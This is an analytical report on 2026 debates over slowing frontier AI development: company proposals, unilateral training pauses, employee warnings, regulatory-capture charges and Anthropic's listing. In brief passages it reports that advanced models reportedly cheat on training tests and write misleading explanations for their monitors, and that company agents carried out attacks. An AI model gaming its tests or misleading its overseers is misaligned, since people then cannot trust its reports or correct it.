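Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to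 curb the country's AI development.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, none of which limits how fast a company trains. Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

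By late November the demands were more specific. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress to guide decisions about more powerful systems, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Two days later Axios published accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They said advanced models were learning to cheat on the tests used to train them and to write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

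On 30 November both companies published proposals.

| | Anthropic (Amodei) | OpenAI (Altman and Greg Brockman) |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one | Evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| When a model becomes too capable | Government can block training or release | Companies must show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further |
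| How to apply it | Federal law | Shared standards, with no mention of Congress |
| Adopted alone | A 14-day version of the wait | Publication of its own progress on one measure |

OpenAI proposes perplexity as the measure, which records how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Tech Trenches points out that the statement has no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives more detail but names no sponsor or bill for his speed limit.

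### What the companies held back

The companies have not simply waited for each other. All of these steps were unilateral:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June | Danger of public release |
| OpenAI | Its largest training run | A few weeks in August | The hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | Safety and security work |
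| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Protection of the model's weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | Time to study the model |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

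OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards. It described a new system, Control Room, that can stop computing tasks run by its models if they look dangerous. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security effort.

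Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably given up much of a several-month lead, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But none of these steps depended on a rival doing the same, so the fear of conceding alone doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. It does seem to limit how long a company will wait and whether it will let anyone else decide when the wait ends.

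The companies also benefited from waiting, because a developer that trains a powerful model before it can protect the weights may spend billions on a model that is then stolen. Better security is worth paying for even if no rival follows, which partly offsets the drawbacks of delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which recovers some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

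Outsiders can't check most of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough to resume. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check compliance or publish a log. Embedded evaluators could check compliance if their access extends to the relevant records.

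### Who moved the companies

The incidents are the best-supported explanation for the slowdown. Amodei names the Hugging Face breach as one of two reasons for changing his mind. OpenAI's August pause came after the company discovered how good Astra was at hacking, and its September pause followed further trouble with its own agents. The decisions came soon after the incidents, and the security work addressed the weaknesses they had exposed. This makes it less likely that executives cited the incidents only because that was less embarrassing than giving in to protesters.

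Employees contributed an idea that several companies could support. Amodei's September essay takes its central phrase from the July letter and links to it. Altman said the same month that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. But Amodei and Pachocki had also signed the letter, whose signatory count combines employees and chief executives, so it is hard to say whether staff persuaded their leaders or joined them.

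The anonymous warnings in November came too late to cause Anthropic's delay. The company had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to prevent theft of its weights. Six days before Amodei's essay, Business Today's *Stop training new models* also mentioned the delay in its summary of the Axios report. The report may have affected when he discussed the delay. Staff could have pressed for the delay privately in the summer, but there is no public record of that.

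There is little sign that street protest affected these decisions. The evidence for press leaks is stronger, though the clearest example concerns a bill rather than a training run. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

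Critics objected that the pre-emption language would override parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise it. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also said that complying with such a bill shouldn't protect companies from liability, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

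Someone with access to the draft leaked it, and outside critics then used it. The midterm results gave Anthropic another reason to soften its position, but its promise to revise the language came before the election. This looks like complementarity between the leaker and the critics. However, the concession was easy for Anthropic to make, because it could change its lobbying position without losing ground to its rivals.

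Google's example makes it harder to credit the combination of employees and outsiders with the training pauses. Google employees also signed the July letter, including Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety, and protesters had gathered outside Google DeepMind in 2025. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Anthropic. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

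Google may have delayed work without announcing it. But all three companies faced both kinds of pressure, so pressure alone doesn't explain why two of them announced pauses. Incidents fit the pattern better, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed attacks by their own agents. Leadership also fits better, since Amodei and Altman had publicly committed to a slower pace.

### The charge of regulatory capture

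David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued, in an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance. He added that the approach wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

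The second complaint doesn't seem to apply to Amodei's proposal, which, according to Tech Trenches, would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The point about fixed costs is stronger. If testing and embedded evaluators cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of the $81 billion it raised when it listed its shares, while a challenger with $1 billion would spend 5%. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, fears that the leading companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

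Unlike the testing rules, the waiting period most disadvantages the company whose new model would speed up its research most, which is usually the leader. A company further back keeps working with what it has. A limit on capability also binds whoever reaches it first. An incumbent that only wanted to keep out challengers would do better to ask for expensive paperwork without a slowdown. So the capture argument is stronger against the testing rules than against the part of the plan that would slow frontier development.

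Dave Karpf's objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) applies regardless of who pays. He accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that only a law can ensure everyone complies. This answers Karpf on enforcement but leaves open how much influence Anthropic would have over the law.

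### No law, and a stock market listing

At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law to slow AI. The executives are asking for help from a government whose president opposes a slowdown, so making the request has had little downside for them so far. This doesn't prove they are insincere. A company that wanted a binding rule and one that only wanted to look responsible could both have published the same essay.

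Their lobbying priorities are more informative. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei backed three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. OpenAI also supported the three bills. They would restrict China and chip sellers such as Nvidia, while the proposal that would restrict Anthropic had no bill text.

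There is a consistent reason for that order. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if all other work stopped, though much of that work would continue under his plan. If export controls slowed China, an American speed limit would put less of that lead at risk. But if Congress passes only the export bills, the US companies will be protected from Chinese competitors without accepting any limit themselves.

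Anthropic's listing on 19 November was the largest initial public offering on record. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings repeatedly coincide with product launches and fundraising, though it concedes it can't prove the timing was deliberate. It also notes that the prospectus presented the training delay to investors as a risk, and that after the listing the delay was presented as an example of responsibility. Tech Trenches still believes the company did delay some training, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

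Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to meet a higher safety standard and not because of any particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the Axios report on employees' fears, a spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show that investors liked the announcement. The shares fell below their offering price in early trading on 24 November, when the Axios report appeared, but that fall is also confounded as evidence of investors' reaction.

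The listing matters for employee insiders whether or not anyone timed the essay around it. Being able to sell their shares gives staff more to lose from a long pause, but it also gives some of them enough money to leave and criticise the company.

### Radical demands and moderate executives

Several groups wanted much more than the executives did. PauseAI and some of the employees who spoke to Axios want a halt to frontier training. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence four days before Amodei's first essay. Amodei places himself between these demands and an unrestricted race. In September he wrote that a pause had made little sense when others proposed it in 2023, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. In November he again rejected a halt but asked for a slowdown.

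The contrast may make his plan look reasonable to some readers, but the people who could enact it haven't responded that way. In the radical flank game, a target settles with moderates because it fears what will happen if it refuses. Trump and Sacks rejected the moderate version. Le Pogam called it the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, and treating pacing as a respectable form of the ban in this way is closer to a negative flank effect.

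Democrats were more receptive. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the worried employees directly. Both were responding to insiders' warnings, and nothing suggests that a proposed ban had made them more supportive of Amodei's plan.

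Nobody has measured whether April's violence changed support for PauseAI or for milder groups, so its effect is also unclear. Transformer describes people online celebrating the attack on Altman's house while AI safety groups condemned it.

The classic game also assumes that the moderates and the target are different people. Amodei is both a moderate asking Congress for a limit and a target for protesters, because he could grant one today. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, and more than a hundred people have protested outside the company in San Francisco. If their demands make a six-week delay look like a sensible compromise, the company gains public approval and the protesters lose some of their leverage over it.

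thezvi proposes a question that would make this harder. Would Amodei support an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it? His stated objections to a pause include the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, which a universal pause would remove, and the benefits that people would forgo, which it would not. An answer would tell campaigners how much of his opposition comes from the cost of conceding alone.
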